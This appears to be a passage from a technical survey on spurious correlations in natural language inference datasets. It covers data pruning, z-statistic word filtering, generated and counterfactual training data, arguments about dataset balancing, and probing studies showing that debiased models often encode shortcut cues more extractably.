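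They confirmed this on photos of faces, where 10% of the men and none of the women in the training data wore glasses. Deleting the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Deleting up to 97% of these men, starting with the easiest, did not improve it. This is a problem for filters that remove predictable examples, although both experiments used cues present in only a small part of the data.

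In MultiNLI, the negation cue is much stronger, and the hardest examples overall are mostly those without it, so deleting them would make the bias worse. Mulchandani and Kim therefore used labels showing which examples contain the cue and deleted the hardest of those. Worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9%, while average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.1%. Group DRO, which needs the same labels, did slightly better on both measures, but pruning doesn't require changing the training procedure.

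Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, tried to measure the difficulty of the spurious cue separately from that of the rest of the example, without group labels. A common bird in front of the wrong background gets a high difficulty score, although the bird itself is easy to recognise. Their method trains two models. The first gives more weight after each epoch to the examples with the lowest loss, so it concentrates on the cue. The second trains by product of experts with the first and is used only to score the data. The first model's average loss over training is the difficulty score for the cue, and the second model's is the score for the rest of the example.

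The method first selects examples that are difficult for the first model, where the cue is probably absent or misleading, and fills any remaining places according to the second score. An ordinary network trained on the selected 10% of Waterbirds reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.2% after training on all the data. Average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%. A random 10% balanced with the true group labels did about as well, at 92.7%, so the method nearly matched the balanced subset without using the labels. It clearly beat that kind of subset on two of the other three datasets. However, all four datasets consist of images, and selecting the hardest examples failed on MultiNLI and CivilComments, which is a reason to test the method on text before relying on it there.

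## Filtering by word statistics and the limits of balanced data

AFLite and dataset cartography choose examples by how a model handles them, so neither identifies the feature that makes an example too easy. Counting words is more direct. If "sleeping" appears with the contradiction label far more often than expected by chance, researchers can delete some of those examples, or add new ones with other labels, until the word no longer predicts the label. They first have to decide which correlations are spurious, and disagreement about that is central to the debate over balanced data.

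### The claim that no single word should predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) took the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that every correlation between a single simple feature and the label in a language understanding task is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if, for every feature x_i, the probability p(y | x_i) is the same for all labels y. In NLI, examples containing "cat" should then be split equally among entailment, neutral and contradiction, and so should examples containing "not".

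The claim is more surprising for sentiment analysis, because "amazing" in a film review usually signals praise. Gardner and colleagues reply that this correlation reflects how often reviewers use the word sincerely. A competent reader knows that it can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence and does not judge the review by that word alone. The researchers accept that a system for sorting real reviews should use the correlation, but they would remove it from a test of language understanding, where the label should depend on combinations of words, such as "not" with "amazing".

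### Why more data from the same source does not help

Gardner and colleagues used a simple model of biased data collection in which an annotator draws examples labeled 0 or 1 from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever an example contains the word x_i and has label 0, the annotator rejects it with probability r and draws again. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles the biases in real datasets, not that people write data this way.

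Half of the drawn examples containing the word have label 1, and the annotator keeps them all. The other half have label 0, and the annotator keeps a share 1 − r of them. The rate of label 1 among the kept examples is therefore

p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

The rate is 0.5 without rejection, 0.56 for r = 0.2, and 0.67 for r = 0.5. It reaches 1 when the annotator rejects every such example. In SNLI, the rate for "nobody" is close to 1.

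The number of examples does not appear in the formula. If n examples contain the word, the observed rate varies around p with variance

p(1 − p) / n = (1 − r) / ((2 − r)² · n)

The formula printed in *Competency Problems* squares the fraction an extra time, apparently by mistake, but the argument does not depend on it. A larger n reduces the standard deviation of the observed rate without changing its mean. With r = 0.2 and 100 occurrences, the observed rate is 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 occurrences, the standard deviation is 0.005 and the bias is obvious. Collecting more data in the same way therefore makes the cue more dependable for a model that uses it.

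Recruiting more annotators helps if their habits differ, because their biases then partly cancel out, but not if the bias comes from something they all share, such as the instructions that may have primed SNLI's workers.

### The z-statistic

The same model leads to a test for individual words. For a word that occurs n times, with a share p̂ of those occurrences under a given label,

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

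where p₀ is the share expected without bias, 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for three. The denominator is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce.

Suppose a word in a three-label dataset appears with the neutral label 40% of the time. If it occurs 2,000 times, the denominator is 0.0105 and z is 0.0667 / 0.0105, or about 6.3. If it occurs only 100 times, the denominator is 0.047 and z is 1.4. SNLI has a vocabulary of about 28,000 words, and testing them all at a significance level of 0.01 would produce many false alarms, so Gardner and colleagues divided that level by 28,000. This puts the threshold for z near 5, which the word exceeds at 2,000 occurrences but not at 100. To cross it, a word that occurs 100 times must appear with the same label about 57% of the time, while a word that occurs 100,000 times needs only 34.1%.

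Earlier studies ranked words by pointwise mutual information, log(p̂ / p₀), which depends only on p̂ when the labels are balanced. That ranking finds words like "nobody" but misses common words that slightly favor one label. Gardner and colleagues found many more biased words in SNLI than this ranking suggests. The two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which fits the workers' habit of adding a purpose to the caption. For entailment, "there" ranked first and "near" fifth.

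To check whether models pick up such weak cues, Gardner and colleagues gave trained models single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z against the 50 with the lowest. When trained on SNLI, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. With RoBERTa trained on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Single-word inputs are unrealistic, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

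They then ran the test on the SNLI examples that cartography classifies as ambiguous, after balancing the labels. Far fewer words crossed the threshold than in a random sample of the same size, and the improvement held for slight correlations as well as extreme ones. The samples had to be the same size because z falls as a dataset shrinks. The result may help explain why models trained on ambiguous examples generalize better, although the comparison does not separate the effect of word statistics from that of the examples' other distinguishing properties.

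The threshold also affects how such results should be interpreted. *ToMATO* (2025), a multiple-choice benchmark about characters' mental states, reports that words with |z| ≥ 1.96 make up 1.16% of its vocabulary, compared with 3.34% to 6.04% in three similar benchmarks. But this cutoff would flag about 5% of common words even in perfectly balanced data, so these percentages are weak evidence of cues in any of the four.

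### Filtering by z and generating replacements

Gardner and colleagues were uneasy about deleting whole examples because of one word. Nearly every SNLI example with "nobody" is a contradiction, so a strict filter would remove the word from the data almost entirely. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, tried to replace what such a filter deletes. Their filter, z-filtering, covers single words and pairs of adjacent words, the length of the hypothesis, its length relative to the premise, word overlap, and the prediction of a hypothesis-only BERT. It builds a new dataset in batches:

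1. Compute z for every feature and label in the examples accepted so far.
2. For each label, list the 20 features with the highest z.
3. Go through the next batch and reject any example that has a feature on the list for its own label. Accept the rest.
4. Repeat until no batches are left.

Filtering kept 127,000 of SNLI's 549,000 training examples but, on its own, did little to improve accuracy on the hard subset. BERT trained on the filtered examples scored 80.5% there, compared with 80.3% after ordinary training, while its accuracy on the ordinary test set fell from 90.5% to 84.9%.

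To generate replacement examples, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write a premise, a label and a hypothesis, in that order. At first, many of its hypotheses did not fit their labels, so the team added a loss that lowers the probability of a hypothesis given a wrong label. They also kept only the pairs for which a RoBERTa model gave the label a probability above 0.95. The generator had learned the cues too, and z-filtering would have rejected about 85% of its SNLI output. They therefore trained it further on the examples that passed the filter, with a penalty on the biased words in those that did not.

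The table shows BERT's accuracy after training on different versions of MultiNLI. The first two columns use the matched development data.

| Training data and method | MultiNLI (%) | Hard subset (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 83.9 | 76.4 | 54.4 |
| Original data plus filtered generated data | 84.7 | 79.0 | 62.6 |
| Filtered original data plus filtered generated data | 82.6 | 78.9 | 67.7 |
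| Product of experts on original data | 84.4 | 78.4 | 63.4 |
| Product of experts on original plus generated data | 85.2 | 80.5 | 68.8 |

Filtering the original data as well gave the largest gain on HANS, 13.3 points, but lowered accuracy on ordinary data by 1.3 points. Keeping all the original examples avoided that loss. The HANS gain is inflated by a low baseline, since ordinary training scored 54.4% here and 61% to 63% in most other studies. The filtered model's 67.7% is about what the product of experts reached elsewhere. HANS scores also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 2.6 to 5.9 points, and the product-of-experts rows come from single runs with settings tuned for each test set. For RoBERTa-large, the generated data raised HANS accuracy from 75.7% to 78.7%, a gain about as large as the standard deviation.

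The final step, z-filtering, contributed less than retraining the generator. When Wu and colleagues added generated data to SNLI, BERT scored 80.9% on the hard subset with data from the generator that had not learned to avoid the cues, 81.5% with unfiltered data from the retrained generator, and 81.8% when that data was z-filtered. All three training sets were the same size.

The filtered data still contains detectable cues. In SNLI, the hypothesis-only model's predictions had the highest z values, from 422 to 436. After filtering and adding generated examples, no feature exceeded about 17.5, which is still well above the threshold of 5 that Gardner and colleagues used. For a feature that occurs 100,000 times, a z of 17 corresponds to a label rate of 35.9% instead of 33.3%.

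### Balancing with edited examples

Another way to balance a word is to edit existing examples so that the label changes. Gardner and colleagues showed that, under strong independence assumptions, this removes a bias when edits change the label half the time, though they doubt that real edits can meet those assumptions. Human edits to two datasets fit this result. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the median rate of label change per word was 0.43, and almost no word in the edited data showed a significant bias. In a set of film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the edited reviews were as biased as the originals.

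Román Jaimes (2025) automated the editing for SNLI in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. The method picks examples whose hypotheses contain word pairs that give away the label, such as "nobody is". A language model then changes a few words of the premise to change the label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. Two language models check each result, and the method keeps only the examples both accept. Because every hypothesis now appears with two labels, its wording no longer indicates which of the two is right.

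To find the word pairs, Román Jaimes modified local mutual information to use the logarithm of the frequency. The usual version ranked "in the" first for contradiction, which Román Jaimes treats as noise. But "in the" occurs 33,127 times with a contradiction rate of 42%, so its z is about 33, a clear bias by the z-test. The new ranking therefore leaves out the frequent, slight correlations that Gardner and colleagues considered important.

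An ELECTRA-small model was first trained on SNLI in the ordinary way, then for three more epochs on 14,631 original examples, an edited version of each, and 29,262 other SNLI examples newly drawn for each epoch. The test set consisted of 468 original pairs and their edited versions. The main measure was consistency, the share of cases in which the model labeled both versions correctly.

| Further training | Ordinary SNLI (%) | Consistency (%) |
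|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| Original and edited pairs only | 84.1 | 81.0 |
| Original and edited pairs plus fresh SNLI examples | 88.4 | 81.0 |

Mixing in ordinary examples recovered most of the lost accuracy without reducing consistency. However, the same pipeline produced the training and test edits, so the model may have learned patterns specific to its edits, and Román Jaimes did not test on HANS or the hard subset. The edited data is also still unbalanced. Half of the "nobody is" examples are contradictions and half are entailments, so a model can still use the phrase to rule out "neutral". In balanced data, each of the three labels would make up a third of these examples.

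Language models introduce cues when they write whole hypotheses. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) recreated part of SNLI with GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B in place of crowd workers. BERT classifiers that read only the hypothesis reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with the 72% that *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports for human-written SNLI. In that follow-up study, a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's data, so GPT-4's hypotheses probably contain cues similar to those in the crowd workers' hypotheses. Editing the premise and keeping the hypothesis fixed avoids this problem, although the edited premises could also contain cues. *CoBA* (2025) breaks each text into subject-predicate-object triples, changes some of them to disrupt several cues at once, and rebuilds the text.

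A small amount of generated data can help large models too. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 SNLI examples, replacing at most 1,500 of them with pairs the model had written before fine-tuning. Short, simple pairs raised average accuracy on five easier out-of-distribution datasets from 79.6% to 83.3% but lowered it on six harder ones from 59.6% to 58.8%. Longer and more complex pairs improved both averages, to 82.2% and 60.9%. Without generated data, choosing the SNLI examples the model was least certain about raised the average on the harder datasets to 61.1%.

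### The case against balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing can never remove all spurious correlations and that trying to do so is a mistake. They found that researchers use "spurious" in three ways. For some it means a correlation with no real reason behind it, such as "cat" with contradiction in SNLI. For others it means any correlation that fails in new contexts, which may include "amazing" with praise. Gardner and colleagues define it as any correlation between a single word and a label.

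Schwartz and Stanovsky accept this last definition for the sake of argument and extend it to pairs of words. Their example is a tiny sentiment dataset:

| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so the dataset satisfies the competency condition. A model can still get every example right by memorizing the word pairs. It would then probably label "not very good" positive, because it contains "very good", and would have to guess when the input is just "good". Balancing single words therefore leaves spurious correlations between word pairs and labels.

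Balancing pairs as well can remove the information needed to learn the task. In the XOR function, the label is 1 if exactly one of two binary digits is 1. Neither digit alone predicts the label, but together they determine it. Balancing the pairs would make the input 01 appear equally often with both labels, leaving nothing to learn. For real text, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document leaves no signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether an intermediate level of balancing removes every spurious correlation and keeps the useful signal.

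They also think that models need many of these correlations. Most texts leave much of the context unstated, and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions. For example, readers assume that someone who receives a gift is happy, and that a statue that does not fit into a suitcase is too large. These assumptions can be wrong, but a model without them would be worse at understanding ordinary text. The exception is social stereotypes, which they want models to unlearn.

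Their third argument is that adversarial filtering made new datasets hard for the models of the time, but larger models caught up, often within a year or two. The table gives F1 for DROP and accuracy for the other datasets.

| Filtered dataset | Task | Score at release | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | What happens next | 59 | 86 |
| HellaSwag | What happens next | 47 | 93 |
| ReCoRD | Reading comprehension | 47 | 94 |
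| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | 47 | 88 |
| αNLI | Choosing an explanation | 69 | 92 |
| WinoGrande | Pronouns | 79 | 90 |

Schwartz and Stanovsky see an arms race in which each generation of models finds subtler correlations than the filter could remove. Scores would also rise if the larger models had simply become better at the tasks, so the results show that filtered datasets do not stay hard but do not establish the reason.

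They concede that balancing removes some spurious correlations, improves generalization and reduces the compute needed for training by shrinking the data. The results of Wu and colleagues support this, since their data improved accuracy on the hard subsets even though measurable cues remained. The impossibility argument applies only to removing every spurious correlation, which most debiasing work does not attempt.

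Instead of balancing data, Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and models that can decline to answer. When they gave a sentiment classifier a sentence saying only that a film had surprised the writer, it labeled the sentence positive with 99.99% confidence. They also suggest replacing large-scale fine-tuning with a few examples in the prompt.

Stacey and colleagues' results offer some support for that last suggestion. On the six harder datasets, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.8% when prompted and 59.6% after fine-tuning on SNLI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 76.9% to 65.9%. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy on SNLI by 7 and 10 points respectively. The fine-tuned models still did much better on the harder datasets than RoBERTa-large trained on all of SNLI, which scored 42.6%. The large models may have seen some of the test data in pretraining.

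### Informative words that are not spurious

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that a word can predict a label without being spurious. Suppose reviewers who mention pizza tend to like it, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "the pizza" with "the movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. In the causal sense, only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious, because changing that word does not affect the label. It is also less reliable, since other reviewers might dislike pizza but would hardly use "amazing" as an insult.

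Eisenstein analysed a small grammar that generates sentences from a subject, a linking phrase that may be negated, and an adjective. Suppose writers use negation in 10% of sentences, equally often in positive and negative reviews. Positive reviews then contain "delicious" or a similar adjective 90% of the time, and negative ones 10% of the time, as in "wasn't delicious". If the dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a review with a positive adjective is positive 90% of the time, although nobody introduced any bias. The adjectives would carry no information about the label only if half of all sentences were negated. Each additional grammar rule adds another such condition, so a fully balanced dataset would be extremely rare.

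A word can also affect the label without predicting it. If writers negate half of all sentences of each kind, neither the negation nor the adjective predicts the label alone, yet changing either one reverses it. Word counts therefore cannot identify spurious correlations without knowledge of the task. Eisenstein sees the two approaches as complementary and thinks balancing is most useful for words that predict the label even though changing them would not affect it.

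The word "not" is hard to classify under the causal view, because it predicts contradiction partly through crowd workers' habits but also changes the meaning of a sentence. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish a feature's probability of necessity from its probability of sufficiency. The first is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The second is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change that label to the one the feature predicts. They call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient. A director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for the sentiment, so a model should ignore it. Negation and word overlap are often necessary but not sufficient, so a model should use them together with the rest of the text.

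Balancing works best for features that are irrelevant to the label, such as the director's name. Once the name no longer correlates with the label, a model gains nothing by using it and should do equally well with any name. Even after balancing, "not" affects the label in combination with other words, so accuracy can differ between sentences with and without it even if the model has learned no shortcut.

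Necessary features are also harder to test. Keeping the cue and changing the label means changing something else in the example, and that change may itself make the example harder. Joshi and colleagues compared non-entailed HANS pairs with non-entailed MultiNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on the HANS pairs and 93.6% on the MultiNLI pairs, while BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives, so low HANS scores may partly reflect unfamiliar grammar.

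### Amplifying the bias instead

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, drew the opposite conclusion from the limits of balancing. If some cues always survive balancing, a balanced dataset hides them and makes it harder to tell whether a model relies on them. They proposed evaluating models by removing the anti-biased examples from the training data and the biased ones from the test data. They do not recommend collecting biased data on purpose.

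They identified anti-biased examples in three ways. The first took the examples on which a model had the lowest average confidence during training, as in cartography. The second did the same with a model that saw only part of the input, such as the hypothesis. The third grouped examples by their internal representations in a fine-tuned model and took those whose label differed from the most common one in their group, which they call minority examples. The biased part of MultiNLI made up 79% of the training data. The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the ordinary MultiNLI data, the three anti-biased test sets and HANS.

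| Training data | Ordinary (%) | Low confidence (%) | Hypothesis-only (%) | Minority examples (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.4 | 59.9 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 78.2 |
| Random 79% | 90.3 | 59.5 | 79.7 | 71.9 | 77.8 |
| Biased 79% | 88.4 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 50.5 | 51.4 |

When Reif and Schwartz removed the minority examples, a fifth of the training data, accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in HANS fell from 56.5% to 2.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell by only 2 points. The removed examples had therefore supplied nearly all of the model's resistance to the overlap cue. Datasets designed to contain fewer cues had the same weakness. For example, accuracy on the minority examples of Adversarial NLI fell from 44.3% to 12.3%.

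Some of the difficulty may come from bad labels, which are common among low-confidence examples. Bad labels affect the low-confidence test set most, but the drop from full to biased training data was smallest there. They cannot explain the HANS result, because templates generate the HANS labels.

Restoring 20% of the minority examples to the training data closed about half the gap. Further additions helped less, and even with 70% restored, the model was less accurate than when trained on the full data. Reif and Schwartz conclude that collecting more counterexamples is not enough and that models need better ways of learning from biased data.

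Existing debiasing methods helped little when the training set contained only biased data. Reif and Schwartz tested two of them in this setting, reweighting examples with a weak learner and training on only the most ambiguous third. On the minority examples of MultiNLI, reweighting scored 50.7% and filtering 51.4%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary training on the same biased data and 71.9% for training on the full dataset. On Quora Question Pairs, reweighting scored 33.1% and filtering 32.5%, compared with 31.3% for ordinary training on the biased data and 73.5% for training on the full dataset. Reweighting raises the influence of anti-biased examples and filtering raises their share of the data, so neither can do much once those examples are gone. Product of experts had the same limitation when He and colleagues tested it with an artificial cue.

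## What debiased models still encode

Accuracy on HANS or FEVER-Symmetric shows whether a model's predictions follow a cue, but not whether the vector used to make those predictions still encodes it. After adversarial training, for instance, new classifiers trained on that vector could often recover the cue. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov ran a similar check on product of experts, debiased focal loss and confidence regularization, and found that these methods usually made the cue easier to recover than ordinary training did.

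### Probes and description length

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's frozen representations. To probe fine-tuned BERT for word overlap, Mendelson and Belinkov removed its NLI classifier, froze the rest of the network, and trained a linear classifier on the [CLS] vector to predict whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

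Probe accuracy can mislead, because a probe with enough data can learn a property that the representation hardly reflects. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) gives an example using ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. A probe on ELMo's lowest layer predicted each word's part of speech with 93.7% accuracy, but reached 96.3% on tags assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary.

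Their alternative is to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels. Suppose Alice has the representations and the labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels. With two equally likely labels, each costs one bit. If both of them have a probe that gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, that label costs only −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. The minimum description length is the smallest total, including the cost of giving Bob the probe. The online code covers that cost indirectly:

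1. Alice sends a small first block of labels at full price.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses this probe to encode the next, larger block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

The total length is

L_online = t₁ · log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p_i is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. If the probe can learn the property from few examples, the code is short. On ELMo's lowest layer, the parts of speech took 173 kilobits and the random tags 302, so description length ranks the two correctly where accuracy does not.

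The compression score divides the length without any probe by the length of the online code:

C = n · log₂ K / L_online

A score of 1 means the representation does not help, and higher scores mean the property is more extractable. The maximum in Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments is 50, because their first block holds 2% of the data. Their overlap probe for MultiNLI has 18,542 training examples, so encoding the labels takes 18,542 bits without a probe. A score of 3.2 corresponds to about 5,800 bits, and a score of 4.9 to about 3,800.

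### The three probing tasks

Each task asks a yes-or-no question about a sentence pair:

- **Negation.** Does the hypothesis (in FEVER, the claim) contain any of 27 words, such as "no", "nobody", "empty" or a word ending in "n't"?
- **Overlap.** Does the premise contain every word of the hypothesis, in any order?
- **Subsequence.** Is the hypothesis an unbroken stretch of the premise?

MultiNLI has too few examples of the constituent heuristic to probe for it. For the other cues, Mendelson and Belinkov took every example with the cue and an equal number without it, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. The subsequence task has only 5,432 training and 154 test examples from MultiNLI.

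They reimplemented the debiasing methods in one codebase and trained each model with five random seeds. The bias-only models were classifiers with hand-chosen features, a BERT trained on 2,000 examples, and TinyBERT.

### More robust models, more extractable cues

The table shows some of the results on MultiNLI. The HANS columns give accuracy on the non-entailed pairs for the matching heuristic.

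| Model | Overlap, compression | Overlap, HANS (%) | Subsequence, compression | Subsequence, HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained BERT, no fine-tuning | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9 | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| Product, TinyBERT trained first | 3.6 | 63.5 | 3.9 | 13.2 |
| Product, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3 | 4.2 | 17.4 |
| Confidence regularization, BERT on 2,000 examples | 4.6 | 53.2 | 4.3 | 18.4 |
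| Focal loss, TinyBERT trained jointly | 4.9 | 74.0 | 4.7 | 57.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning makes overlap much easier to extract, and all eight debiased models made it easier still. Focal loss with a jointly trained TinyBERT raised accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs from 38.9% to 74.0%, but it also raised compression, which is higher when overlap is easier to extract, from 3.2 to 4.9. The size of the accuracy gain is uncertain because the ordinary model's score had a standard deviation of 18.8 points between runs. The compression scores varied less, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3.

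Compression also rose within a single method, the focal loss, where a higher γ discounts biased examples more steeply. When Mendelson and Belinkov increased γ from 1 to 4, both overlap and subsequence became more extractable.

Debiasing had little effect on how easily probes could extract nine general properties of sentences, such as the tense of the main verb and the number of the subject. Fine-tuning on MultiNLI mostly made these properties harder to extract than they were in pretrained BERT, with or without debiasing.

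### How strong the link is

Mendelson and Belinkov tested whether the most robust models also had the most extractable cues by correlating the gain in out-of-distribution accuracy with compression across the debiased models.

| Cue | Dataset | Number of models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | SNLI | 6 | 0.757 |
| Negation | MultiNLI | 7 | −0.257 |
| Negation | FEVER | 7 | 0.289 |
| Overlap | SNLI | 7 | 0.752 |
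| Overlap | MultiNLI | 8 | 0.358 |
| Subsequence | SNLI | 7 | 0.672 |
| Subsequence | MultiNLI | 8 | 0.626 |

Six of the seven correlations are positive, but each is based on only six or seven models. To be significant at the 5% level, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 with seven models and 0.81 with six. None of them reaches its threshold, although the one for SNLI overlap comes very close. The evidence that debiasing makes cues more extractable is stronger than the evidence that more robust models have more extractable cues.

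The exception, negation on MultiNLI, fits this reading. Compression rose in every debiased model, from 2.42 to between 2.60 and 2.85, but accuracy on the hard subset stayed between 75.6% and 77.8%, compared with 76.7% for ordinary training. Accuracy varied too little for the correlation to mean much. The hard subset also covers all hypothesis-only cues, not just negation. On FEVER, compression for negation rose only slightly, from 2.97 to at most 3.31.

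On SNLI, confidence regularization and focal loss with a TinyBERT trained beforehand reduced compression for overlap from 4.6 to 4.2 and 4.1, yet both models did better than the ordinary one on HANS. For four of the other five models, compression was only 0.3 or 0.4 higher than for the ordinary model, which is within one standard deviation. A model can therefore become more robust without an increase in extractability.

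### Why debiasing could make a cue easier to extract

One possible explanation is that a network must encode a cue to correct for it. In the earlier worked example, where a cue for entailment is right 80% of the time, focal loss trains the model to give entailment a low probability when the cue is its only evidence: 0.16 with γ = 2, 0.04 with γ = 3 and 0.01 with γ = 4. To produce such low probabilities, the network has to separate examples with the cue from examples without it, and the separation has to grow with γ.

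The experiment does not test this interpretation, which is also incomplete. Ordinary training also makes the output depend on the cue, with a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.33. In the worked example, focal loss with γ = 1 makes the output depend less on the cue than ordinary training does, but compression on MultiNLI was already higher than the ordinary model's at γ = 1.

Joshi and colleagues argue that overlap and negation stay in the representation because the task needs them in combination with other features. For example, a network that represents "not good" as a unit also encodes the presence of "not". To estimate how often the label depends on a cue, they had a language model replace the cue in a sample of 20 examples and checked the labels by hand. The label changed about 80% of the time for negation and 70% for overlap.

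For comparison, one experiment added a cue that the task never needs. It put "!!" at the end of the hypothesis in 25% of MultiNLI examples, 90% of them neutral, and fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the modified data. The table gives the compression scores.

| Training | Overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling to balance the cue | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Group DRO | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |
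| Product of experts | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |

Balancing the data made "!!" much harder to extract but had almost no effect on overlap or negation, as we would expect if models keep cues that they need to combine with other features. Product of experts and focal loss, though, left "!!" almost fully extractable, even though it is useless for the task. The need to combine features cannot explain this, but the need to correct for the cue could. Even after subsampling, a probe detected "!!" with 97.7% accuracy, so the model still encoded it.

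The same difference appeared in artificial sequences of ten symbols. When the label depended only on whether the first two symbols matched, an irrelevant symbol became less extractable as its correlation with the label weakened. When the symbol's presence reversed the label, it stayed easy to extract even if it was uncorrelated with the label.

### What a probe cannot show

A probe can extract information from a representation even if the model's own classifier doesn't use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained recurrent networks on MultiNLI pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe then identified the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Much of this information came from the pretrained word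 vectors. Without them, accuracy fell to about 63% for both networks.

In an artificial task, Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. The letter had no connection with the label, but a probe still detected it well above chance, and larger representations retained more of it. They concluded that a negative probing result can be more informative than a positive one. If a probe can't find a feature in a representation, the classifier on top of it has little of that feature to use.

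Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by deleting a property and measuring the damage. Their method trains a linear classifier to predict the property, removes the direction it relies on from the representation, and repeats this until no linear classifier beats guessing the most common label. As a control, it also removes the same number of random directions. They applied it to pretrained BERT's ability to predict the words of a sentence:

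| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction before (%) | After removing the property (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe can easily detect where phrases start, but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the effect of removing the property (rank correlation of about 0.09). These probes used BERT's final layer, so the network may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

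High compression scores for overlap therefore do not show that a debiased model still relies on the cue, and the model's better HANS results suggest that it relies on the cue less, or in a different way. Fine-tuning raised the overlap scores from 1.9 to 3.2, so they are not just left over from pretraining. Mendelson and Belinkov write that greater extractability is "not necessarily a bad trait". For example, their negation probe only detects whether a negation word is present, which a model that understands negation would also have to represent.

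Joshi and colleagues ran the closest thing to an amnesic test for these cues. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on data in which the cue did not predict the label, then deleted the cue with the same projection method. After about 300 rounds, overlap information had largely disappeared, and accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap had dropped sharply. Deleting "!!" had little effect. Removing overlap information would probably make a representation worse for NLI.

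Leftover information is a bigger problem when the goal is to remove an attribute such as gender, or when someone trains a new classifier on the representation, since that classifier could learn the cue again. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) applied the same measure to models debiased for gender during fine-tuning. The measure indicated successful debiasing better than an adapted version of the standard test for bias in word vectors, and it exposed cases of superficial debiasing.

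### Contrastive learning on the features

*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) aims to reduce the extractability of bias. Its method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), adds a loss on the representations rather than the predictions. The loss moves the representations of some pairs of examples closer together and those of other pairs further apart.

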